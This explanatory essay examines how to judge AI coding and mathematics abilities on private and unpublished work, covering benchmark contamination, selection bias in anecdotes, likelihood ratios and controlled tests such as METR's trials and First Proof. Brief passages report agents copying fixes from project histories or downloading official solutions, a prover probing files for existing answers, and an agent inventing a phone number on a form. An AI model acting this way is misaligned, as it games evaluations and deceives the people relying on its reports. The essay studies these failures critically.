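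The commercial tasks may simply be harder. Scale chose the public projects partly for their popularity and their resemblance to professional software. The commercial code came from companies Scale had acquired, startups its employees had founded, and codebases it had bought. Nothing in this process ensured that the two sets were equally difficult. Deng and colleagues say that the commercial projects have complex build systems and many layers of dependencies. Scale's engineers set up a working environment for each project, which saved the agents from installing everything, but the agents still had to find their way around an unfamiliar system.

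The mix of languages could matter just as much. On the public tasks, models generally did better in Python and Go than in JavaScript and TypeScript. A hypothetical model might solve 30% of Python and Go tasks and 15% of JavaScript and TypeScript tasks, whether the code is public or not. It would score 22.5% on a public set split evenly between the two pairs, but 18% on a commercial set with four-fifths of its tasks in JavaScript and TypeScript. That difference is nearly as large as Opus 4.1's gap. Deng and colleagues ran their detailed analysis only on the public set, to avoid leaking commercial code, so outsiders can't adjust for language mix using the real figures.

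Differences between languages can be larger. BlueOptima's *Benchmarking the Real-World Coding Performance of LLMs* tested 57 models on refactoring (improving the design of code without changing what it does) and found that the success rate in JavaScript was 8.6 times the rate in C. BlueOptima sells software analytics and used its own service to pick the faults that the models had to fix. That is less of a concern for comparing languages than for the company's main claim, that even the best models succeed less than 23% of the time on real code. BlueOptima's *AI coding tools succeed on less than 23% of real-world tasks* (2026) contrasts this figure with scores above 85% on public benchmarks, but those benchmarks use different tasks and scoring rules.

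Models, like people, have more trouble with messy code. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) reports that models refactoring code were 15–30% less likely to break it if it scored well on a measure of how easily people can maintain it. A young startup may have put off tidying its code, but plenty of open-source code is messy too.

Public projects are probably better documented than private ones. Ahmed and colleagues point out that open-source projects often have thorough documentation because they depend on newcomers. The few programmers at a startup can ask each other instead. If an agent fails on private code because nobody wrote down what `mode=3` does, it might have failed in the same way on a public project with equally poor documentation.

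Faulty tests could also produce a gap. OpenAI audited the public tasks and judged about 30% of them broken. In one example, the description asked for one space at the start of a line, but the hidden test required two. A model that solves 70% of sound tasks and fails all the broken ones would score 49% on a set with 30% broken tasks and 42% on a set with 40%. OpenAI audited only the public set, and outsiders can't inspect the commercial one.

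### Signs of memorisation

None of this rules out memorisation, and the broken tasks offer some evidence for it. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit that judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Some tests required exactly the class names the original programmers had used, which an agent could have memorised from public code but would have to guess on a private project.

OpenAI's figures suggest that something like this happens. The best model it mentions passed 80.3% of the public tasks and failed 19.7%, while human reviewers marked 34.1% as broken. Even if every task the model failed was broken, it still passed broken tasks that make up 14.4% of the benchmark. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests are too lenient, but the reviewers gave that as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark. The model therefore passed at least 5% of the benchmark despite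 overly strict tests or a missing or misleading instruction.

Memorisation is one possible reason, but the model may instead have inferred the expected behaviour from nearby code or made a lucky guess. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' stored histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that this led the testing firm Artificial Analysis to drop the benchmark.

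The differences between models are also suggestive. GPT-5.4 was 7.2 points ahead of Opus 4.6 on the public tasks and 3.7 points behind it on the commercial ones. If the commercial tasks were harder by the same amount for every model, the order wouldn't reverse. GPT-5.4 may have gained more from training on the public projects, or it may be weaker in the languages the startups used. The reversal could also be due to chance. It is at least 2.2 standard errors if the tasks are independent, but clustering lowers that figure, and this pair is the most extreme of the six possible.

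BlueOptima's *Exposure Without Mastery* (2026) reports that greater exposure to code was linked to lower success at refactoring it, the opposite of what memorisation would predict. The company's public summary doesn't explain how it measured exposure, which is hard to do when AI developers keep their training data secret. Without that explanation, the result is weak evidence either way.

### What a matched comparison would need

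To isolate the effect of exposure, researchers would have to compare public and private tasks that are alike in other respects. They could match each private task with a public one in the same language that requires a change of similar size, in a project with similar documentation and code quality. The same people should write both task descriptions and check both sets of tests. The agents should have the same harness, budget and number of turns on both tasks.

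Ahmed and colleagues did some of this by preparing both kinds of code the same way, keeping the languages separate and confirming that the public and private functions were of similar length. Their C# result is therefore better evidence about exposure than a larger gap between poorly matched sets would be.

Researchers can't match private and public tasks on everything that affects difficulty, so they also need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the models. They could ask programmers who know none of the projects to attempt a sample of each. If the programmers also fail more often on the private tasks, or take much longer, those tasks are harder for reasons unrelated to training data.

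A model with published training data, such as Olmo 3, could serve as another control. Researchers would first search its data to confirm that it contains neither the public nor the private projects. Any gap between the model's public and private scores would then have to come from something other than exposure. If a commercial model of similar ability had a much larger gap, exposure would be a more likely cause. The models need similar ability because one that solves 4% of the public tasks has little room to do worse on the private ones.

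Scale's held-out set could help answer the narrower question of whether models have gained from the published benchmark itself, for instance through practice on its tasks. The set uses public code, but Scale has never released its tasks. If models did much better on the public tasks than on these, the published benchmark probably helped them. Scale says it is keeping the set to check for this kind of overfitting, but it has not published any scores. A matched study would also need many more repositories than Scale used, because extra tasks from the same 11 projects would do little to reduce the uncertainty.

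### If there were no gap

Equal scores on public and private code would be weaker evidence of wide generalization than they might seem, because a difference in difficulty can hide the effect of memorization. For example, a model might gain 10 points on the public tasks from memorised code and 10 points on the private tasks because they happen to be easier.

Small tests can also miss a real gap. For Opus 4.6, the measured gap is 4.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 12 points even if all the tasks are independent. The gap is not statistically significant, but Opus 4.6's true solve rate could still be 12 points lower on private code.

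Even a precise finding of no gap would apply only to the kind of private code tested. Ahmed and colleagues found a gap in code completion for C++ but not for C#, so a test of C# alone would have missed it. Private tasks may also have semantic duplicates in the training data, in which case a model could do equally well on private and public code without being tested on anything unfamiliar.

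## Which private results get reported?

Scale gave every model the same list of private tasks and counted every failure. Most accounts of AI on private work come from less formal tests. An owner chooses something to try, decides whether it worked, and may tell people about it. Each of those decisions can filter out some kinds of results more than others.

### From an attempt to a story

Suppose the invoicing firm has fifty programming jobs waiting, and one of its programmers wants to see what a coding agent can do. She probably won't pick a job at random. If she hopes to save time, she will pick one that looks suitable, such as the payment reminders, but if she doubts the agent, she may pick one she expects it to fail at, such as the pallet refunds.

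Someone working privately can also try a job more than once. If an agent succeeds in 5% of attempts at a hard job, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give about a 40% chance of at least one success. People rarely keep count, and they usually stop as soon as something works. Someone who already has a working program has little reason to run the job again to see whether the agent can repeat its success.

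The person who asked for the work usually then judges the result. Code that passes the firm's tests looks finished, even if it will charge a pallet deposit twice next quarter. A post written the same evening won't include that fault, because nobody has found it yet.

Many results never leave the firm. The programmer may think her success too ordinary to mention, or worry that a failure reflects badly on her instructions. Her employer may forbid her to describe the code. Confidentiality restricts professional evaluators too. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check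 them against that evidence. Confidentiality probably hides good results as well as bad ones, since a firm with a useful method may not want competitors to copy it.

Other people then choose what to repeat, and they tend to drop the details. They might shorten "it handled the third job we gave it, on the fourth attempt, after we pointed it to the right file" to "it handled our private codebase", which is easier to pass on.

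All of this is selection bias, because the cases people hear about differ systematically from the full set of cases. Survivorship bias is a form that is harder to correct, because a bad result removes the people or projects that could have reported it. Suppose two startups each build a product with an agent. One does well, but at the other the agent makes such a mess of the code that the founders give up, delete the repository and take other jobs. A researcher who surveys startups a year later will reach only the first, even if every startup replies. If the second had stayed in business but kept quiet about its result, the researcher could still have asked.

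### How the filters change the numbers

Suppose 10,000 people each give a model a hard private task, and it succeeds for 2% of them. Successes are exciting, so 30% of the people who see the model succeed post about it, compared with only 1% of the others.

| Outcome | People | Share who post | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 200 | 30% | 60 |
| Failure | 9,800 | 1% | 98 |

Of the 158 posts, 60 (38%) describe successes. A reader who treated the posts as a fair sample would overestimate the success rate by a factor of 19. The reader might not suspect this, because most of the posts still describe failures and the discussion looks balanced.

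In general, the odds of success among posts are the odds among all attempts multiplied by the ratio of the two posting rates:

60/98 = (200/9,800) × (30%/1%).

If we knew that people were 30 times as likely to post a success as a failure, we could divide the odds of success among the posts by 30 to get the true odds. But nobody knows that ratio for real posts, and the estimate depends heavily on it. If people posted 3% of successes instead of 30%, only about 6% of the posts would describe successes.

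Failures can also be overrepresented, because an agent that deletes a customer database makes a better story than one that renames a column correctly. Suppose 10,000 people give a model a routine job and it succeeds for 95% of them. If 1% of the people whose job succeeded post about it, and 20% of the people whose job failed do, there will be 95 posts about successes and 100 about failures. A reader going by these posts would think the model fails about half the time.

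The number of people trying matters as well. If 100 people independently try something with a 5% success rate, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

If 100 people independently try to get a model to do a job, the chance that at least one succeeds is practically 100% at a 50% success rate, and still 63% at a 1% success rate. A report of one success is therefore weak evidence about the rate. (Real attempts are not fully independent, because everyone will fail at a job beyond the model's ability.) If the report is accurate, it does show that the rate isn't zero. The next section discusses how much further it should move an estimate.

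### What a denominator adds

None of these examples includes the number of attempts from which the reported results came. Recent work in mathematics shows how much that number matters. The problems are public, so the results are not evidence about private work, but some developers have disclosed how many problems they tried.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" on problems that had seen no real progress for at least a decade. Willison noticed that OpenAI said each result cost less than $2,000, but not how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) repeated a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems, which would make the success rate 2%. The rumour could easily be wrong.

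OpenAI was more open in October, when it released several hundred further results. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it promised statistics on attempted problems and estimates of the computing power used. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the resulting papers into 372 groups, one for each problem with a result.

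That is about 9% of the problems, but not all the results were full solutions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 234 problems, and reported special cases solved in another 27%. So just under 6% of the problems were fully solved. That rate is remarkably high for major open problems, at an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result, but it is probably much lower than most people would guess from a list of 372 results.

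OpenAI's disclosures also help with two other filters, retries and judging. Dent reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) that, according to the company, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. Of the results, 42% had a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen within four days of the release. Leech and colleagues describe such repairs as normal for mathematics at this level.

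Even when we know how many problems a model attempted, its success rate needs interpreting, because the rate depends on how hard the chosen problems are. Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. The lower rate in October doesn't mean that the model got worse.

In May, Google DeepMind had published both the number of problems its system tried and the number it solved. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) reports that the system, AlphaProof Nexus, solved 9 of 353 open problems (2.5%) from a collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. The 353 problems may have been selected beforehand, since Aarhus University credits one of its mathematicians, a co-author of the study, with "identifying suitable problems" as well as validating the solutions.

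The study also gives a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem, which seems to cover only the successful runs. *h1* (2026), a later paper that compares its own prover with DeepMind's, follows DeepMind in reporting "inference cost conditional on success". If each of the 353 attempts had cost $300, the total would have been $105,900, or nearly $11,800 per solved problem. A programmer also leaves out the cost of failures when they say that an agent built a feature for $4 but don't mention the features it never finished.

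Some reported fractions look like success rates but aren't. In another project, an AI system screened 700 Erdős problems that a database listed as open, and human experts evaluated its findings. The result was 13 out of 700. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that the 13 include answers the system found in existing literature as well as ones it worked out. Nobody had separately checked that each of the 700 problems was really open, so the denominator is unreliable too.

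AI looks much more successful in published papers than in these counts. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) reviewed mathematics papers that made substantial use of AI and found 717 records of named open problems. Only 103 of those problems were still open, and another 93 were partly resolved. Part of the difference could be that mathematicians often worked on the problems alongside the AI and may have chosen easier ones. But people mostly write papers about problems they have solved, so a collection of papers would show a high success rate even if the tools rarely worked.

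A published list of attempts also lets other people repeat the test. DeepMind tried AlphaProof Nexus on 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a catalogue of number patterns, and reported resolving 44. Three months later, *OEIS Open* (2026) tested newer general-purpose models on the same 492, with one run each and a $50 limit per conjecture. It also reported that DeepMind had released only 38 proofs.

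| Report | Resolved | Attempted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | 10 | Not stated | Unknown |
| OpenAI, October 2026, all results | 372 | About 4,000 | 9% |
| OpenAI, October 2026, full solutions | About 234 | About 4,000 | 6% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős problems | 9 | 353 | 2.5% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, number sequences | 44 | 492 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, same number sequences | About 148 | 492 | 30% |

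Only the last two rows support a direct comparison between systems, because both systems attempted the same list.

### How well people judge their own results

A computer can check a Lean proof, but owners of private code often make claims that are harder to check, such as that the agent saved them a week. METR has tested how accurate such claims are.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 programmers. The programmers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they already worked on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI tools on each task. They completed 246 tasks, noted how long each took and usually recorded their screens.

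Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The jobs actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

The programmers' forecasts separated long jobs from short ones fairly well, so they weren't bad at estimating time in general. The effect of AI is harder to judge because a programmer does each job only once, with AI or without it, and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and easier work may feel faster. Outside experts did even worse. Machine learning specialists predicted a 38% time saving, and economists predicted 39%.

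The slowdown applies to a narrow situation. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, the programmers had worked on them for an average of five years, and they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers say their results are consistent with large time savings on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The trial measured speed, and people can more easily see whether a program runs than judge how much time an agent saved. So the trial is a good reason to discount a report that an agent saved someone a week, but a weaker reason to doubt a report that its code passed every test.

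Even in this trial, participants chose which tasks to submit. One of them wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* about holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. Large, open-ended tasks were also left out, although AI might have helped more with those.

### What has changed since

METR began a second trial in August 2025, and this filter badly damaged it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 jobs. The returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

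METR calls these results unreliable. More programmers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One described avoiding tasks that "AI can finish" in two hours but would otherwise take twenty.

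METR therefore thinks the true saving was probably larger than its estimates. Selection usually biases anecdotes in the opposite direction, because people like to post about the kind of jobs that these programmers kept out of the experiment. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing jobs and programmers and estimates a 20% speedup, using assumptions that deliberately lean towards high values.

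Some posts soon dropped the caveats and presented the second trial as proof of an 18% productivity boost, as Bowley (2026) describes in *METR's developer productivity research*. The original finding of a slowdown had also spread widely. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* recalls that it was "all over the place", but its writer only came across the February update some time after it appeared.

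Based on conversations with participants, METR believes AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, so the 19% slowdown is out of date as an estimate for current agents. People may still misjudge how much AI helps them, though. As of May 2026, METR knew of no other study that had compared how much people believed AI sped them up with its measured effect on them.

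In a survey of 349 technical workers that spring, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median claimed gain in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could look at public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they remembered the first trial.

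Newer studies avoid some of these filters. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that gave all participants the same task, so they couldn't withhold tasks that suited AI. Participants were randomly assigned to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours to make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours. This comparison shows how much more the newer model helped than the older one, but not how either group would have done without AI.

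Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied private work through records rather than opinions, using 300 million events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms that had adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the firms' software output didn't rise to match. When programmers used agents, code review took longer and more of the code needed revision. A programmer at such a firm could truthfully report a large gain that hardly changed the firm's overall output.

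### What anecdotes are good for

Anecdotes come from real work, including jobs that no benchmark would contain. METR notes in its survey report that benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade. Nobody is likely to build a benchmark around delayed pallet refunds, for example, so if agents often get the rules for these refunds wrong, a company that handles them will probably be the first to notice.

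Users can also report on a new model the day it comes out, while a careful trial takes months and may cover tools that people have stopped using. When METR's second trial was inconclusive, METR relied on participants' accounts. These had their own biases, but they were better evidence of the direction of change than the trial's damaged measurements.

An anecdote can reveal an ability that nobody had thought to test. Kelsey Piper's single beach photograph led other people to run the more careful tests of o3 described earlier. In July 2026, a social media post announced that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, was false. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a paper on a mathematics benchmark, cites an article about why this "tiny social media post" had mathematicians rethinking AI. One valid counterexample disproves a conjecture, no matter how many failed attempts came before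 it. Similarly, one success is enough to show that a model can do something at least once, but showing that it usually can requires knowing the total number of attempts.

Researchers also find faults by chance. *h1* reports that its prover, during testing, tried to explore the computer's files through a tool meant for checking proofs. The researchers had already cut off its access to existing solutions, and they then told the model this to keep it from wasting its budget on the search. The benchmark counted only proofs, so it would not have revealed this behavior.

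People who post about private work could make their anecdotes much more useful by also saying how they chose the job, how many others they tried and how many attempts each one took. A report such as "It did two of the five jobs we gave it" gives the total number of jobs tried, even if that number is small. If the owner of the work registers the five jobs before starting, they can't quietly change the total later.

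## How much should one private result change an estimate?

Suppose the invoicing firm chooses one job in advance, the pallet refunds, and gives it to an agent once, and the agent gets it right. The firm can't work out a success rate from one result, but it can use probability theory to estimate how much it has learned.

### The likelihood ratio

Call it the broad hypothesis that the model's ability extends to unfamiliar cases, and the narrow hypothesis that its ability depends on similar items in the training data. The success supports the broad hypothesis only if it was more probable under that hypothesis than under the narrow one. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable:

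likelihood ratio = P(success if broad) / P(success if narrow).

To update a belief, multiply its odds by this ratio. (The odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is odds of 1 and 75% is odds of 3.)

For illustration, say that the agent had a 0.6 chance of success under the broad hypothesis. Under the narrow one, it had a 0.5 chance if the training data contains a similar item and 0.05 if it doesn't. The firm doesn't know which, so it has to average the two. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that a similar item exists, the probability of success under the narrow hypothesis is

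0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.41,

and the ratio is 0.6/0.41, or about 1.5. If a good search for similar items finds nothing and cuts that chance to 10%, the ratio rises to about 6.3. The table shows what happens to someone who started out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely.

| Chance that a similar item exists | P(success if narrow) | Ratio for a success | 50% becomes | Ratio for a failure | 50% becomes |
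|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.41 | 1.5 | 59% | 0.68 | 40% |
| 10% | 0.095 | 6.3 | 86% | 0.44 | 31% |

The agent did the same thing in both rows, so all the extra weight comes from the search. Even if the firm were certain that nothing similar existed, the ratio would be only 12.

The starting probability also matters. A sceptic who gave the broad hypothesis a 10% chance would end at 41% after the search, not 86%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) give a real example from medicine in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. They estimated the test's false-positive rate at 1 in 14,000, which makes the likelihood ratio about 14,000. But the disorder affects 1 baby in 250,000, so the probability that she had it was only about 5%.

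### What the example assumes

The numbers above are invented, and the calculation also assumes, among other things, that the agent didn't fetch the answer. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, discarded early runs on public coding tasks because agents with web access had downloaded the official fix in 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models.

The example also ignores the help a model may get from the firm's own files. If those files supplied most of the answer, as Willison's account of private libraries suggests they often do, success becomes likely under both hypotheses. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, for example, the ratio would be about 1.1.

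The strength of the evidence also depends on how accurately the firm judges success. METR (2026) asked maintainers of open-source projects to review AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automated tests, and found that the maintainers would have rejected many of them. If the firm's tests wrongly pass one in five failed attempts, the ratio after a good search falls from 6.3 to 2.5. It falls because failed attempts are more common under the narrow hypothesis, so lenient tests produce more false successes under that hypothesis.

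The calculation also assumes that nobody picked out this result because it was a success. Suppose the firm had given the agent ten comparable jobs and would have told people about any that worked. At least one success is then almost certain under the broad hypothesis, but it also has a 63% chance under the narrow one. The ratio drops to 1.6, and an even prior rises only to 61%. The ratio drops because of the unmentioned attempts, so readers who know that the firm made only one attempt can still use the ratio of 6.3, even if the firm would have kept quiet about a failure.

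The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one it would probably have failed if it were false. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) summarises her argument that selection can make a procedure more error-prone and therefore less severe. A procedure that produces a success story 63% of the time under the narrow hypothesis is not a severe test of the broad one. A single job chosen in advance is a more severe test, because it would produce a success only 9.5% of the time under the narrow hypothesis.

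*Error and Inference* (2011), a critique of Mayo's approach, points out that severity depends on how one models the case where the claim is false. The likelihood ratio has the same weakness, because the 9.5% is only as reliable as the firm's guess about how well a model with narrow ability would do.

Rerunning the same job adds less evidence than the first run did. If the agent gets the pallet refunds right a second time, the firm can't multiply by 6.3 again, because a similar item in the training data would have helped both times. The two successes together have a ratio of about 13, not the 40 that multiplying would give. A different unusual job, with its own search, would usually be more informative.

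A very surprising success can be evidence that the model had already seen the solution. OpenAI became suspicious of SWE-bench Verified partly because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. If a model had a 2% chance of passing such a task through skill alone, and a 50% chance if it had seen the fix, a pass would multiply the odds that it had seen the fix by 25.

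### What one success can prove

A single success refutes the claim that no model can do something. In *Claude's Cycles*, the computer scientist Donald Knuth (2026) describes a success that made him say he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI. He had spent several weeks on a problem about a cube-shaped grid of points, *m* along each side, with three one-way arrows leaving every point. The problem is to divide all the arrows into three closed routes that each visit every point exactly once.

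Knuth's friend Filip Stappers gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6. After about an hour and 31 recorded explorations, it found a construction that worked for the odd values of *m* it tried. Stappers checked the construction for every odd *m* from 3 to 101, Knuth proved that it always works, and Kim Morrison formalized the proof in Lean. This one result shows that a language model can solve an open problem that has occupied an expert for weeks.

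The case gives less support to the broad hypothesis. Stappers had to restart Claude after errors and kept reminding it to write down its progress. Knuth posts drafts of his book online, so the question may have been public. Someone also found a relevant 2025 paper that Knuth had missed, although it doesn't solve the problem.

Doctors and regulators have long acted on single cases. Aronson and Hauben (2006) argue in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence* that for some bad reactions to drugs, one well-documented report is enough to establish the cause. According to *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, case reports were part of the evidence for 71% of the withdrawals between 1953 and 2013, though the share has fallen to 35% since 2000. A case report can establish that a drug sometimes damages the liver, but a doctor can't use it to calculate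 a patient's risk.

In a single-patient trial, doctors alternate a drug with a placebo to learn more about one patient, but the result applies mainly to that patient. Similarly, the firm would learn little about its other jobs by running the pallet job with and without the manual.

Even an existence claim has to specify what the model did. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, had an agent build a simple breathing-exercise app and publish it on Apple's App Store. Apple approved the app, and the agent needed avoidable help only once. But the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review form, and the app's sound switch did nothing. The experiment shows that an agent can get a simple app approved, but not that it can do the whole job properly.

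### How reliable is a perfect record?

Suppose the firm gives the agent ten similar jobs and it succeeds at all of them. If the true failure rate is *p* and the jobs are independent, the chance of ten straight successes is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This equals 5% when *p* is about 26%, so by the usual 95% standard, the perfect record is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%.

Under the statistical rule of three, if *n* trials produce no failures, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths. They gave it for series of more than 30 patients. With ten patients, it slightly overestimates the limit.

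| Successes without a failure | Exact upper limit on the failure rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Not usable |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |

A firm with relevant records can often estimate the failure rate more precisely. Winkler and colleagues discuss a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the reaction rate. But the old agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. When Winkler and colleagues assumed beforehand that the new agent was probably about as safe, the limit fell to 0.11%. The firm could use an earlier model's record on the same kind of job in this way, if it has reason to think the new model is similar or better. Without such records, ten successes leave the failure rate very uncertain, and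 ten successful date checks are not evidence that the model handles pallet refunds reliably.

A model can be much less reliable than its occasional successes suggest. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested models on 136 groups of four closely related questions, all easy for people. They ran each question six times and used the results to estimate how a model would do on 16 attempts per group, four for each question. By this estimate, the five best models were sure to get at least one of the 16 attempts right in every group, but on average they had only an 85.8% chance of getting all 16 right.

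Small differences in accuracy also matter more over repeated attempts. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts, but 29.4 points behind when all 16 attempts had to be right. A firm that tried each model once would probably see no difference, but notice one after running the same kind of job every day for a month.

### What one failure means

In the example, a failure after a good search lowers the estimate from 50% to 31%, assuming the agent could have succeeded. If there is a 50% chance that the job was impossible, perhaps because the rule about open complaints was missing from the files, the estimate falls only to 42%.

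Many of the tasks that models fail are impossible. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. When Kelly and colleagues audited 251 groups of questions that people had found easy, they threw out 115 for reasons such as ambiguous wording or wrong reference answers.

Both sets consisted of questions that models had got wrong. Choosing questions this way favors faulty ones, because even a perfect model is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. An owner who keeps a list of a model's failures will collect faulty tests in the same way.

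A poor result can also come from the harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a model very little room for context. Changing only how the harness handled old tool results and stalled work raised the number of tasks the model solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code.

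Liu and Han's own results suggest that the choice between well-made harnesses usually matters less. They ran seven models in three popular harnesses and found that none was consistently best. On 45 hard tasks, switching harnesses changed a median of 13% of outcomes, the same as rerunning one harness. The main exceptions involved particular pairings of model and harness. For example, one harness did 8 to 9 points worse than the others with one Qwen model, probably because it didn't let the model continue after a response hit the length limit. Someone investigating a failure should therefore check the logs for cut-off responses and missing tools before blaming the model or switching products.

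The 13% also means that a single failure on a hard job may be bad luck. It is also weak evidence about how the model would do on similar jobs. Kelly and colleagues found that when a model failed one question, it was only slightly more likely to fail the others in the same group of four. For the 12 best models, most groups with any failures had only one.

Ten failures in a row are stronger evidence, but by the same arithmetic they are still compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. They are also evidence only about the model tested. After succeeding with odd values of *m*, Claude Opus 4.6 got stuck on the even ones, and eventually it could no longer write and run its test programs correctly. Stappers tried again for about four hours on 2 March 2026 and got only a partial solution. By 4 March, another of Knuth's friends had code from GPT-5.3-Codex that worked for every even *m* he tested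 from 8 to 200, and GPT-5.4 Pro soon proved that it works for every even *m* from 8 upwards.

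## What have controlled tests on unpublished work found?

Stappers happened to try Claude on Knuth's problem, and Knuth might never have written about it if Claude had failed. In a controlled test, the organisers fix the problems and rules in advance and report every result. The main test of this kind on unpublished work is First Proof, in which mathematicians supply problems they have solved but not published. It ran three times in 2026, and the organisers changed the design between rounds to fix weaknesses.

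| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | About 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the AI systems | Anyone who wanted to | The organisers | The organisers |
| Who checked the answers | Volunteers, in online discussion | About 30 experts, who did not know which system wrote what | About 30 experts, under the same rule |
| Score for a wrong answer | None | Rejection | Can be below zero |
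| Credit to earlier work | Not graded | Referees commented, but it could not fail a correct proof | Separate score |

### February: open to anyone

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted ten questions from their own research. Most were lemmas, small results proved on the way to a larger one. They put encrypted answers online at the same time and made them readable about a week later.

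The organisers also gave the questions to two public models, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. Two of the ten questions, 9 and 10, received correct answers, and closely related work had already been published for both. Joe Kileel, who contributed Question 9, noted that it extends a theorem in a paper he had published with colleagues in 2024, so a model that found the paper would have a "warm-start". Tamara Kolda thought the model's answer to Question 10 was better than her own. She then searched for a likely phrase and found the main idea in an earlier paper by other people.

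Question 1 was exposed more directly, because Martin Hairer had once posted a very short sketch of the proof on his homepage. ChatGPT cited the sketch as if it were a detailed proof. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that the models still failed to fill in the gaps.

The organisers, who are leading mathematicians, chose unpublished work specifically to avoid contamination. They had written that the answers had never appeared on the internet, in talks or in any public forum, but material online still gave substantial help with three of their ten questions. The owner of a private codebase is unlikely to know more about similar public code than they knew about related public mathematics.

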